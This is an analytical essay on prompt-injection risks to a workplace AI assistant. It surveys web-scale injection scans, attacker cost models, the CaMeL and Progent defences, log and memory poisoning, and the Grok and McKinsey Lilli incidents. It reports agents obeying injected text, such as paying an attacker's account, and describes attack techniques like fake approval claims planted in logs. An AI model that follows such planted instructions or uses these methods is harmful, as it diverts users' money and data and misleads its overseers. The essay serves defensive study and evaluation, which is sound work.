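The attacks researchers have found on the web are much cruder than the ones Google tests against. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl. They looked for 3,963 known phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts searched. They found more through two search services for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387.

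54 templates accounted for 95% of these injections, and almost all were simply instructions for the model to drop its task and do something else. Many of the people who planted them were not attackers in the usual sense. In the Common Crawl sample, the sites' own operators planted about 80% of the injections. Thousands of injections in the full collection were meant to protect content from AI scrapers or expose bots, and only 13 were meant to extract data.

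Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed it 8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for closed-source models across all formats. Some of the other low rates are misleading because some pages were too long for a model to process. The models had no tools, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an injection would lead to a harmful action.

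Google reached a similar conclusion from a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its staff searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few experiments with data theft or file deletion. They did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google reported only the percentage, so the number of extra pages could be small.

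Both scans started from known phrases, so they were bound to find crude injections and likely to miss optimised ones. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. They add that a website can hide an injection from an archive's crawler by showing it only to AI agents, and that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has observed obfuscated injections in its own data. Neither scan covered private mailboxes or shared documents, where Dana's assistant is most exposed. There is good evidence that crude attacks are common, but little evidence about how rare sophisticated ones are.

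### When an attack pays

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker will choose the cheapest strategy that works, and won't attack if even that is too expensive. A simple model makes this more precise. Let *F* be the fixed cost of finding an attack, *c* the cost of each use, *p* the chance that a use succeeds, *V* the value of a success to the attacker, and *n* the number of uses. Each use earns *pV* on average and costs *c*, so the attack pays when

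*n*(*pV* − *c*) > *F*.

If *pV* is greater than *c*, the attacker breaks even after *F*/(*pV* − *c*) uses. If it isn't, no number of uses will recover the fixed cost.

Suppose someone develops an e-mail that causes assistants like Dana's to change a supplier's bank details. Finding wording that works costs $6,000, and each e-mail costs $1 to prepare and send. One in 500 succeeds, and a success is worth $2,000. (These figures are invented.) Each e-mail therefore brings in $4 on average, for a profit of $3. On average, the attacker has lost $5,700 after 100 e-mails, breaks even after 2,000, and has made $24,000 after 10,000. The attack is profitable only because the attacker can reuse it on many companies.

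The table shows how a defence or cheaper tools would change this, with *V* fixed at $2,000.

| Situation | *F* | *c* | *p* | Average profit per use, before *F* | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | $6,000 | $1.00 | 0.2% | $3.00 | 2,000 |
| A defence halves the success rate | $6,000 | $1.00 | 0.1% | $1.00 | 6,000 |
| A defence cuts it to a quarter | $6,000 | $1.00 | 0.05% | $0 | Never breaks even |
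| The same defence, with cheaper e-mails | $6,000 | $0.03 | 0.05% | $0.97 | About 6,190 |
| The same defence, with cheaper e-mails and a cheaper search | $600 | $0.03 | 0.05% | $0.97 | About 620 |

Halving the success rate triples the number of targets the attacker needs to break even, because each e-mail still costs the same. This is the best argument for imperfect defences. A filter that lets through half of all attacks would fail the strongest-attacker standard, but it could make this attack unprofitable for anyone who can't reach 6,000 targets.

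The model also helps explain Anthropic's concern with universal jailbreaks. An attacker who finds one spends *F* once and can use it on hundreds of questions, whereas if a jailbreak works on only one question, that answer alone has to be worth *F*. If someone publishes a jailbreak, *F* falls to almost nothing for everyone else. Anthropic's risk report accordingly discusses highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks separately.

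Cost deters attackers much less when the target is valuable. If Dana's tracker contained a $1 million payment and the attack had a 2% chance of diverting it, a single e-mail would earn $20,000 on average, more than three times the original fixed cost. *V* also doesn't measure the harm to the victim. A thief might sell Dana's contracts for $500, and her company might lose a major customer as a result. Someone who wants to build a weapon or take revenge may not care about profit.

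### Cheaper attacks and the value of delay

Automation is already reducing some of these costs. Phishing Tackle, a security blog, describes an academic study in which software generated personalised phishing messages from e-mail addresses and sent them to 7,700 people. Personalisation nearly tripled the click rate and cost about three US cents a message. The last two rows of the table use that price, and there a defence that had made the attack worthless no longer does.

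Automation can lower the fixed cost too. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini with 16 cooperating agents, which did much of the searching that a skilled person would otherwise have to do, although running them still costs money. Google reports that criminals have begun to automate their operations with AI agents, and expects injection attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as a result.

Attackers may use crude methods only because these still work, so crude attacks are a poor guide to what a defence will face in a few years. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the injections they found have modest effects partly because most are fixed text, and they warn against treating those effects as a long-term limit. In phishing, sophisticated evasion is already increasingly common, according to *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, which examined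 messages that had passed every security layer at five companies.

Defenders can reply that raising an attacker's costs prevents harm even if the attacker eventually adapts. Suppose the assistant's developer notices the e-mail in the earlier example and blocks it after 3,000 uses. Without a defence, the attacker would have made $3,000. With a defence that halves the success rate, they would have lost $3,000, and might not have started. Gilmer and colleagues describe a real spam filter built to catch deliberately misspelled words. It could not stop every possible spam message, but it was useful because spammers were using that trick at the time.

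This reply assumes that defenders notice attacks and respond faster than attackers can launch new ones. DShield's *The low, low cost of (committing) cybercrime* explains why that is difficult with phishing. Security products soon block most generic messages, but altering a message costs so little that phishing is still worthwhile if only one message in 10,000 succeeds. Blocking one version of an injection would likewise achieve little if the next version cost a few dollars.

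Gilmer and colleagues themselves warn against relying too heavily on an attacker's limitations. They count 18 image defences that researchers had already broken, and they endorse older advice close to Kerckhoffs's principle. For Dana's company, a cheap filter may be worth installing against mass e-mails. But having that filter would be a poor reason to let the assistant change the bank details for a million-dollar payment, because an attacker could afford to develop an injection for that payment alone, and the company might notice only after the money had gone.

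## The view that limits must be enforced outside the model

Dana's company could also assume that someone will eventually deceive the model, and plan for that. On this view, ordinary software should limit which actions the model can take. An e-mail may trick the assistant into trying to forward Dana's contracts to an outsider, but the contracts will not leave the company if the software that sends messages accepts only internal addresses.

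The assumption is reasonable. The attacking program in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* also extracted every planted secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings on. It took no more than 10 rounds against Gemini and GPT-5.4, and longer against Claude.

An external check also makes repeated attempts less useful to an attacker. A model may follow an injection after ignoring it many times, but a fixed rule that blocks an action blocks it every time. More attempts help only if the attacker finds a harmful action that the rules permit, or a point where a model or a person still makes the decision.

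### Three ideas from the 1970s

This approach is much older than LLMs. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) trace it to three ideas in computer security. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach and so has an interest in its success.

James Anderson described the reference monitor in 1972. It is a component that checks every attempted access against a policy, and it has to meet three requirements:

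- The system must always invoke it. If the assistant can also change the payment tracker through a built-in script that skips the check, the check is useless.
- It must be tamperproof. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit the rules with the same tool it uses to edit Dana's files.
- It must be small enough to verify. A person can read a page of rules and a short program that applies them, but nobody can read through an LLM's parameters and confirm that it will refuse.

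Least privilege, a principle Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975, means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. To tell Dana's team what is due, the assistant needs to read supplier e-mails and post one internal message, but it doesn't need permission to write to strangers. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that a model's permissions determine how much damage it can do. An agent that cannot write to protected data cannot delete it, while a model that is fairly resistant to attack can still do a lot of harm if it has too many permissions.

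K. J. Biba's integrity model (1977) ranks programs and data by reliability. A program that reads less reliable data drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its own level. Suppose the company ranks outside e-mail at the bottom and the payment tracker near the top. Once the assistant has read an e-mail from a supplier, it can no longer change the tracker, so an injection in the e-mail cannot divert a payment that way.

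Biba's rules also prevent the assistant from doing what Dana asked, because she wants the tracker to reflect what suppliers have written. The usual solution is endorsement, in which a trusted person approves a specific change. Designers of recent systems have had to decide how much of this approval to automate.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a design by the programmer Simon Willison that keeps the model that plans apart from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together. For Dana's request, the steps would be as follows:

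1. A planning model reads Dana's request, but none of the e-mails or documents, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program might fetch this week's supplier e-mails, extract the amount and due date from each, enter them in the tracker and send a list to her team.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a value from an e-mail, a second model reads the e-mail and extracts the value. This model cannot call tools or send instructions back to the planning model.
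4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Making the plan first protects the control flow, meaning which actions happen and in what order. If an e-mail contains an instruction to forward contracts, it cannot add that step, because the program was written before the e-mail was read.

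The labels protect the data flow. An attacker might leave the plan alone and supply a false account number for one of its steps. A policy can forbid writing any account number that came from an e-mail, or sending a contract to anyone who isn't on its list of permitted readers.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in CaMeL's own results, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended system. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. A lower completion figure, 67%, also circulates, so any figure for CaMeL should be quoted with the model and the edition of the paper.

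*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even the restricted version of Python lets errors redirect a program and lets code inspect itself. These features make it hard to prove, before a program runs, where its data can go, which weakens the claim that the system is verifiable.

### Progent: a rule for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a check between an agent and its tools that can be added to an existing assistant without replacing the way it plans. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on the values passed to it, and either allows or forbids matching calls. Rules that forbid calls take effect first, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. When Progent blocks a call, it sends the agent an error message explaining why, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

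Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so an LLM writes them. It receives only Dana's request and the list of tools. Its rules might allow the assistant to search for supplier e-mails, read and change the tracker, and post to her team's channel. The company can add permanent rules, such as a ban on changing bank details, that the rules for one request cannot override.

The assistant may discover partway through that it needs another permission, and this is where an injection could do damage. After a tool call, an LLM first decides whether the rules might need updating, without seeing the tool's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes new rules. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two sets. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* allow, Progent applies the new rules *P*′ automatically only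 when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The new rules must not allow anything that the old ones blocked, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. A proposal to restrict the assistant to this week's rows in the tracker would pass. If a malicious e-mail led the LLM to propose sending mail outside the company, the solver would detect an expansion, and the change would need explicit approval. Only 6% of updates in their AgentDojo tests needed approval.

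With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different hotel, because these fall outside Progent's threat model.

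In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. This was a hard test of Progent as a whole, but it meant that monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the result. The 1.0% figure therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, while 2.5% succeeded when the initial rules stayed unchanged.

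*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may cause Progent's updates to loosen its rules. The solver detects such changes, but they take effect unless a person refuses them. Repetition doesn't weaken the solver's check, but an attacker who keeps planting plausible requests for permission can try to wear down the person who must refuse them.

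### Tests with adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues left this family of defences out of their adaptive tests. Shi and colleagues ran their own tests of Progent with three adaptive attacks, including written requests for the rule writer to permit the attacker's tools. Attack success rose only slightly.

In LaunchSafe, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and Progent's rule writer. They ran the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites (banking, workplace chat, and office work) three times. Average attack success fell from 25.8% without a defence to 4.2% with Progent. They then tried to get the rule writer to allow a harmful action by presenting it as a routine step that someone had already authorised. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

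The averages include the office suite, where no attack succeeded even without Progent. In the other two suites, the averages were about 39% without a defence, 6% with Progent and 4% with the new attack. In this setting, Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many LLM calls.

An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one provides very little evidence about the defence. A real attacker could go back to the standard text, so the 2.6% cannot be an upper limit. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. The three runs used the same attack on the same tasks, so their close agreement shows that the experiment is repeatable, not that other attacks would fail. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of this and name attacks that use only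 permitted actions as the next thing to try.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test. An attacking program wrote an injection and revised it over six rounds. Its only feedback was the number of times the injection had succeeded across a set of user requests, and it had no information about which defence was in place. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack present, followed by the share of attacks that succeeded.

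| Agent's model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 63.2% / 7.7% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 57.9% / 3.6% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 38.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

Both defences resisted attacks far better than the filters. The same program raised the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from zero to 28%. Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 3 to 11 percentage points, and CaMeL lowered it by 25 to 51. CaMeL's completion rates are also well below the 77% reported with o3, probably in part because the planning model has to write a correct program before it sees any data. The comparison with the o3 result is loose because Ma and colleagues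 used different models and left out AgentDojo's office suite.

This is decent evidence, but it falls short of the strictest standard. Ma and colleagues allowed only six rounds, involved no people, and ran each test once. They also developed the attacks on Progent using a cheaper rule writer than the one in the final test, so an attacker who practised on the real configuration might do better. Several of the researchers built competing defences, although their results favour CaMeL on security.

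### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Most AgentDojo tasks suit this kind of defence. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. They built 60 tasks that all require this, with more tools, longer sequences of steps and outside text that contains useful instructions, such as an instruction to log in on a checkout page.

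Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of these tasks with Progent and 46.7% without a defence. Gemini-2.5-Flash completed 1.7% with Progent and 36.7% without a defence. Li and colleagues attribute Progent's losses to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for a large set of tools. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it also completed none of the tasks on any model tested, which left attackers little opportunity.

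*DRIFT* (2025), which introduces a rival system, reports a similar result on the six AgentDojo tasks that need replanning. DRIFT completed 17.8% of them and CaMeL completed none. Hao Li is the first author of both *AgentDyn* and *DRIFT*, so these comparisons aren't disinterested. CaMeL needs policies written for each set of tools, and better policies might have helped it. But no policy would let a plan written in advance handle a request like "do whatever the suppliers ask".

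For Dana's company, this probably means dividing the work. Routine tracker updates can follow a fixed plan, while open-ended requests should run with few permissions or stop for approval.

### Harm that the rules permit

Ma and colleagues describe an attack on an agent whose user asked it to pay a December bill. The attacker's text looked like an ordinary billing notice, with no obvious instruction, and gave a new account for the payment. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker.

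A Progent rule that allows payment to whichever account is listed on the bill would permit the same transfer. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. CaMeL can do more against such attacks because its policies check where each value came from. In tests by Ma and colleagues, no banking attack succeeded against CaMeL on any of the five models, but it completed only 38% to 44% of ordinary banking tasks.

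Dana could approve each payment herself, but she would need a way to recognise a false account number. If the assistant asks her to confirm forty correct changes every Friday, she may well approve the forty-first without reading it. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in this approach is how to handle tasks in which an important action has to depend on untrusted text.

Labels can also be wrong. CaMeL and Progent both treat the user's request as trusted, so if Dana pastes a paragraph from a supplier's e-mail into her request, they treat the attacker's words as hers. FIDES, another system that tracks the origin of data, trusts any value that someone forgets to label. Forty employees can edit the payment tracker, and a single label for the whole file would treat them all alike.

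Another gap is side channels, which are routes by which information escapes without anyone sending it directly. Suppose a program sends a supplier a routine message only if a confidential contract contains a certain clause. The message's content reveals nothing and passes the check, but the supplier can learn about the contract from whether the message arrives. An error that stops a program partway can reveal information in a similar way. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated both kinds of leak in their own system.

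Finally, checks on actions do not prevent false text in the assistant's answers. Dana also asked what is due this week. If an e-mail causes the assistant to list an invented invoice, the assistant makes no forbidden tool call, but Dana may pay the invoice by hand. Shi and colleagues leave such attacks out of Progent's scope, and the CaMeL paper also excludes them.

### What the trusted base contains

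These systems guarantee that injected text cannot cause an action the rules forbid, provided that every action passes through the check, the rules and labels are correct, and nobody has altered the software that applies them. The check, the rules, the labels and the software are therefore all part of the trusted base.

For Dana's assistant, the trusted base includes the rules, the program that checks tool calls against them, and whatever marks an e-mail as coming from outside. CaMeL adds the interpreter, and Progent adds the solver and the person who approves expansions. The trusted base may be larger than the company expects if Progent runs as a proxy in front of a finished product, because it then cannot monitor tools built into the product.

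None of the tests covers a compromised trusted base. Narisetty and colleagues allow their attacker to know the whole design and adapt to it, but not to control "the model weights or the enforcement layer". Shi and colleagues assume an honest user and an attacker who cannot change the agent's internals. Ma and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the model, the defence or the software that runs the tools.

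These assumptions cover a stranger who emails Dana and, if the tracker is labeled untrusted, a colleague who edits it. They do not cover an employee who attacks through their own request, because both systems use that request to determine what to permit. Only the company's permanent rules would limit that employee, and only if the employee could not edit them.

An outsider might reach the trusted base too. Matsuoka describes malicious instructions that persist in plugins, configuration files and hooks (code that runs automatically at set points). If the assistant has permission to change its own configuration, an injection that looks like a routine file edit could weaken the check meant to stop the next injection. The company can prevent this by storing the rules where the assistant cannot change them.

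That precaution doesn't help against the people who maintain the rules. In a small company, one person in IT may configure the assistant, write its policies and keep its logs. Anyone who steals that person's password then controls the entire trusted base.

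## The view that the attacker may already have access inside

An outsider who steals an employee's password can reach everything that employee can. Dana's company also gives logins to contractors, and its assistant depends on plug-ins and services from other firms, which attackers might compromise. On this view, disloyal staff, stolen accounts and compromised components are ordinary threats. If the company tests its assistant only against attackers without access and lets it trust everything behind the login, it hasn't prepared for these threats.

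An insider may have access that the attackers in the strictest tests lack. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of knowledge, feedback and attempts, but let them write only where an outsider's text would normally appear. An insider may know nothing about machine learning and try only once, yet be able to edit a file that the assistant treats as reliable.

### Insiders in security standards

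*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for protecting a model's parameters from theft. Each level describes the attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers most professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. Levels 4 and 5 cover operations by increasingly capable states.

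RAND leaves insiders out of level 2, though it warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. From level 3 upwards, defenders must assume that the attacker has unexpected access or abilities. The attacker might be an insider, know of a software flaw that nobody else has found, or have studied the system for longer than its developers. RAND's measures include giving fewer people access, requiring more than one person to authorise sensitive operations, and limiting the number of queries from one set of credentials. These measures also help against outsiders who impersonate employees, so they are useful even to a company with loyal staff.

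The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including two specialists in insider threats, and found general agreement that insiders are a significant source of risk. A company can't infer from this how often employees attack. RAND's estimates of which attacks are feasible also apply to a single operation, and RAND notes that someone is more likely to succeed if there are many attempts.

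RAND has since extended the levels without replacing them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add five levels for protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI systems in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and programmes to detect insider threats again start at level 3. The experts they consulted rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Outside RAND, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for the highest level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

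These levels apply only partly to Dana's company, which doesn't own the model's parameters. A colleague who wants to divert a payment doesn't need to steal them, and RAND excludes data poisoning and most prompt injection. RAND's order of threats still applies, with insiders introduced alongside organised criminals, well before the most capable states.

RAND also recommends increasingly strict forms of zero trust at the first four levels. NIST describes this approach in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). A company should not trust a user or device merely because it is on the company's network or belongs to the company. Software should check each request for access and grant only the permissions the request needs.

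Zero trust would help against a stolen laptop, but it mainly controls who can open or change a file. A colleague with permission to edit the payment tracker would pass its checks, so the company still has to decide whether a line that colleague adds should influence what the assistant does for Dana. To apply zero trust to text, the company would have to stop treating a file's location on an internal drive as a reason to follow instructions in it.

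### Strangers' text in security logs

An outsider can put text into a company's internal systems without logging in. When they contact the company's website, the server records the address they requested, the name of their browser and any username they tried. The outsider chooses all of these. If the security team uses an LLM to read the logs, the outsider can add instructions to the model's input by including them in a request.

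Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with an attacker who had no credentials and could not alter the logs afterwards. The attacker knew that an LLM would read the logs but not what its prompt said. For each test condition, Pandey and Bhujang generated 120 malicious log entries and planted text in one field of each. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response.

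False claims of approval from a security administrator got malicious entries classified as harmless 68% of the time when there was no defence, while plain commands to ignore earlier instructions never did. Summaries were even more vulnerable, and 96% of them omitted the attack, played it down or called it harmless when the planted text imitated the end of the log and added a verdict. Hardly any of these contained an explicit "benign" label, so a check for that label would have missed almost all of them.

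Two defences together, limiting the model to fixed answers and marking the log fields as untrusted, reduced the attacks' average success rate across all tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. But the false claims of approval, one of the most effective attacks, succeeded in 33% of classifications under this combination, compared with 15% when Pandey and Bhujang only marked the fields. A company that chose its defence by the average would therefore have been more vulnerable to this attack than one that only marked the fields.

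These rates come from one older model and artificial logs, so they are weak evidence of how often current models would fail. The attacker also had no chance to revise the text. However, the route into the logs doesn't depend on the model, and it matters for insider attacks because a company would use the same logs to investigate them. An employee who can read the assistant's summaries can see which planted text worked, something a stranger usually can't do.

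### Memory poisoning from outside

Reaching an assistant's memory is harder because the planted text has to survive several steps. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three. The assistant must save the attacker's claim, although it usually summarises what it reads. When a related question comes up later, the software must pick that memory out from many others. Finally, the model must act on it.

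A change that helps an attack at one step can hurt it at another. In tests of four earlier attacks, rewording the text to make it easier to find later reduced how often the assistant saved the claim, from 59.4% of cases to 47.3%.

Zang and colleagues' attack, PIPEPOISON, deals with this by rehearsing the whole sequence on the attacker's own copy of a pipeline. The attacker fills the copy's memory with plausible notes and gives it a draft text. A program measures how well the draft does at each step, and an LLM revises the draft to improve the step that limits its success. After at most 50 rounds, the attacker publishes the text and waits for an assistant to read it. The attacker never queries the real pipeline and receives no feedback from it.

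Zang and colleagues tested the attack on 12 combinations of agent software and memory system, using GPT-5.4 as the model. Each target already held 1,000 ordinary memories, including the correct answers to the test questions. When the attacker's copy had the same components as the target, the planted text changed the assistant's behaviour as intended in 73.4% of cases on average, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier attack. Without planted text, the assistants did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases. In a separate test, the attack succeeded in 58% to 64% of cases when both the software and the models differed from those the attacker had practised on.

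All these figures depend on the assistant reading the planted text. In the main tests, a tool returned that text as one of three items. When the tool returned ten items, the success rate fell to about half. A stranger depends on Dana's assistant visiting the right web page, but a colleague can put the text in a file she uses every week.

None of the eight defences that Zang and colleagues tried stopped the attack. The most effective one merged memories that contradicted each other, which left success rates of 41% to 48%. Labelling memories from tools as untrusted left rates of 51% to 56%. The attacker didn't know about the defences, so the attack might succeed more often if the text were adapted to get past them.

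### Shared memory and shared documents

Other memory attacks need more access. Zang and colleagues explain that MINJA, an earlier attack, works through ordinary conversations with the assistant, but what the attacker types has to end up in a memory that the victim also uses. If Dana's department shares one memory, any colleague there could try this. AgentPoison, also an earlier attack, requires the attacker to write entries directly into the memory. In Dana's company, only an operator or someone who had broken into the database could do that.

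Shared documents give an employee similar reach. Two studies from 2024 are the usual starting points. In *PoisonedRAG*, Wei Zou and colleagues attacked systems that search a collection of documents before answering. For each question they targeted, they added five texts to a collection of millions, and the system gave the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. In *ConfusedPilot*, Ayush RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that text in a shared document could corrupt the answers that Copilot for Microsoft 365 gave to other employees.

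The success rates in those studies come from older models, but Chang et al. showed that defences restricting only untrusted sources still let a colleague's instruction through.

An employee who edits an existing file may also have an easier task than an attacker who adds a new one. The texts in *PoisonedRAG* had to outrank others to appear in the search results. PIPEPOISON has the same limitation, and its success rate fell to between 34% and 39% when the assistant retrieved only one memory at a time. A line in the payment tracker doesn't need to outrank anything, because Dana's request names the tracker and the assistant has to open it.

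### Changes to the system prompt

An operator who can edit the system prompt doesn't need to deceive the model, because developers train models to follow that prompt. The best-known case involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then answered unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa.

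According to xAI, whoever made the change circumvented its review process for prompts. The company did not name anyone or explain how they did it. Newsday (2025), in a report credited to the Associated Press, states that an xAI employee made the change. xAI's statement is less direct, but in it the company promises measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". Grok also posted that a rogue employee was responsible, although a chatbot's reply is not evidence of who edited its prompt.

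One edit affected replies across a social network, so the attacker did not need repeated attempts. People noticed within a day because the replies were so strange. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change. The company also began publishing Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. If someone at Dana's company had told the assistant to prefer one supplier's invoices, the replies would have looked normal, and the change could have lasted much longer.

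An outsider may gain an operator's access through a flaw in ordinary software. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes a February 2026 test of Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. CodeWall, a security company, gave an AI agent only McKinsey's domain name. The agent found 22 entry points that required no login, one of which was open to SQL injection. It then made 15 attempts, learning more about the database from each error message. Within two hours, by CodeWall's account, it could read from and write to the whole production database.

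CodeWall reports that this database also held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. CodeWall does not claim to have rewritten them itself. McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said it fixed it within hours. Its investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. McKinsey's statement doesn't mention the prompts.

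The claim that someone could have rewritten the prompts therefore depends on CodeWall, which sells this kind of testing. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* repeats the figure of 95 writable prompts, but it is summarizing CodeWall's test, not independently confirming the result. The claim is plausible, since McKinsey confirmed a flaw and companies often keep an application's settings in its main database. CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", which is too general because a company can configure a database to record every change.

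A security director quoted in The Stack called the Lilli flaws classic failures of application security that happened to reach an AI system. That seems right, and it means a company could have an excellent defence against prompt injection and still lose control of its assistant. The agent aimed its repeated attempts at the database software, where a filter on the model's input would not have caught them.

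### What insiders know

Besides having write access, insiders may know the real system prompt, have read the documents the assistant uses, and be able to rehearse on the company's own assistant. Considering this knowledge separately from write access is useful because an attacker can have one without the other. Someone with a newly stolen password may be able to edit files without knowing how the assistant uses them. Conversely, an outsider can gain knowledge without gaining write access. Zingg and colleagues argue that when developers publish a model's parameters, training data or training methods, attackers can use them to improve their attacks.

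Rehearsing on a copy helps an attacker only if the copy behaves like the target. Pandey and Bhujang used a real model and also built a simulated log analyst based on published results. The simulation predicted that plain commands would get 92% of undefended malicious entries classified as harmless, but they never worked on the real model. An attacker who practised on that simulation would have chosen a method that always failed. This is an extreme case because the simulation was a simple program.

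The PIPEPOISON experiments are better evidence of how much accurate knowledge helps an attacker. Zang and colleagues varied how long the attacker tuned the text before publishing it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on one pipeline that matched the attacker's copy and on three that did not.

| Target compared with the attacker's copies | Moderate tuning | Heavy tuning |
|---|---|---|
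| Same components | 73% | 91% |
| Different software | 67% | 58% |
| Different models | 67% | 54% |
| Different software and models | 69% | 46% |

In the last three rows, the attacker practised on three copies that shared some components with the target but not the whole combination. With moderate tuning, having an exact copy raised the success rate by only a few percentage points. With heavy tuning, the text succeeded 91% of the time on the pipeline it was built for, but it was too specialised to work as well on others. If each attacker chooses the more effective amount of tuning, knowing the exact pipeline raises the success rate by 22 to 24 points.

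It also saves effort. In the matched tests, the attacker needed an average of 4.6 rounds of revision, compared with 27.8 when preparing for a target with unfamiliar software and models.

A copy is also useful because the attacker can look inside it. Zang and colleagues' program could normally see what the assistant had saved and retrieved. When they let it see only whether each complete attack had worked, its success rate on the matching pipeline dropped from 73% to 43%. A stranger would need a copy to see what the assistant saves and retrieves, but an operator who can read the real assistant's memory and logs would not.

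A real insider might gain more than these figures suggest, because even the attacker with a matching copy didn't know the target's internal prompts, its rules for retrieving memories or what its memory contained. But Hofer and colleagues' attackers gained nothing from knowing the exact user task. Knowing the pipeline's components may be more useful than knowing what Dana will type, though the experiments used different attacks and so don't establish which facts matter most.

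Knowledge is also harder to take away than access. Dana's company can close an employee's account on the day they leave, but the former employee will still remember how the assistant works and what the payment tracker looks like. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with AI techniques, which can leak through a conversation or a conference talk. The company is therefore safer if it assumes that attackers know the pipeline, as Kerckhoffs advised, and concentrates on limiting what each person can change.

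### The objection that an unlimited insider defeats everything

Sceptics can argue that this view doesn't help designers. Someone who can rewrite the assistant's rules, alter its logs and approve their own changes will defeat any defence the company installs. If every design fails, testing designs against this attacker gives no reason to prefer one over another.

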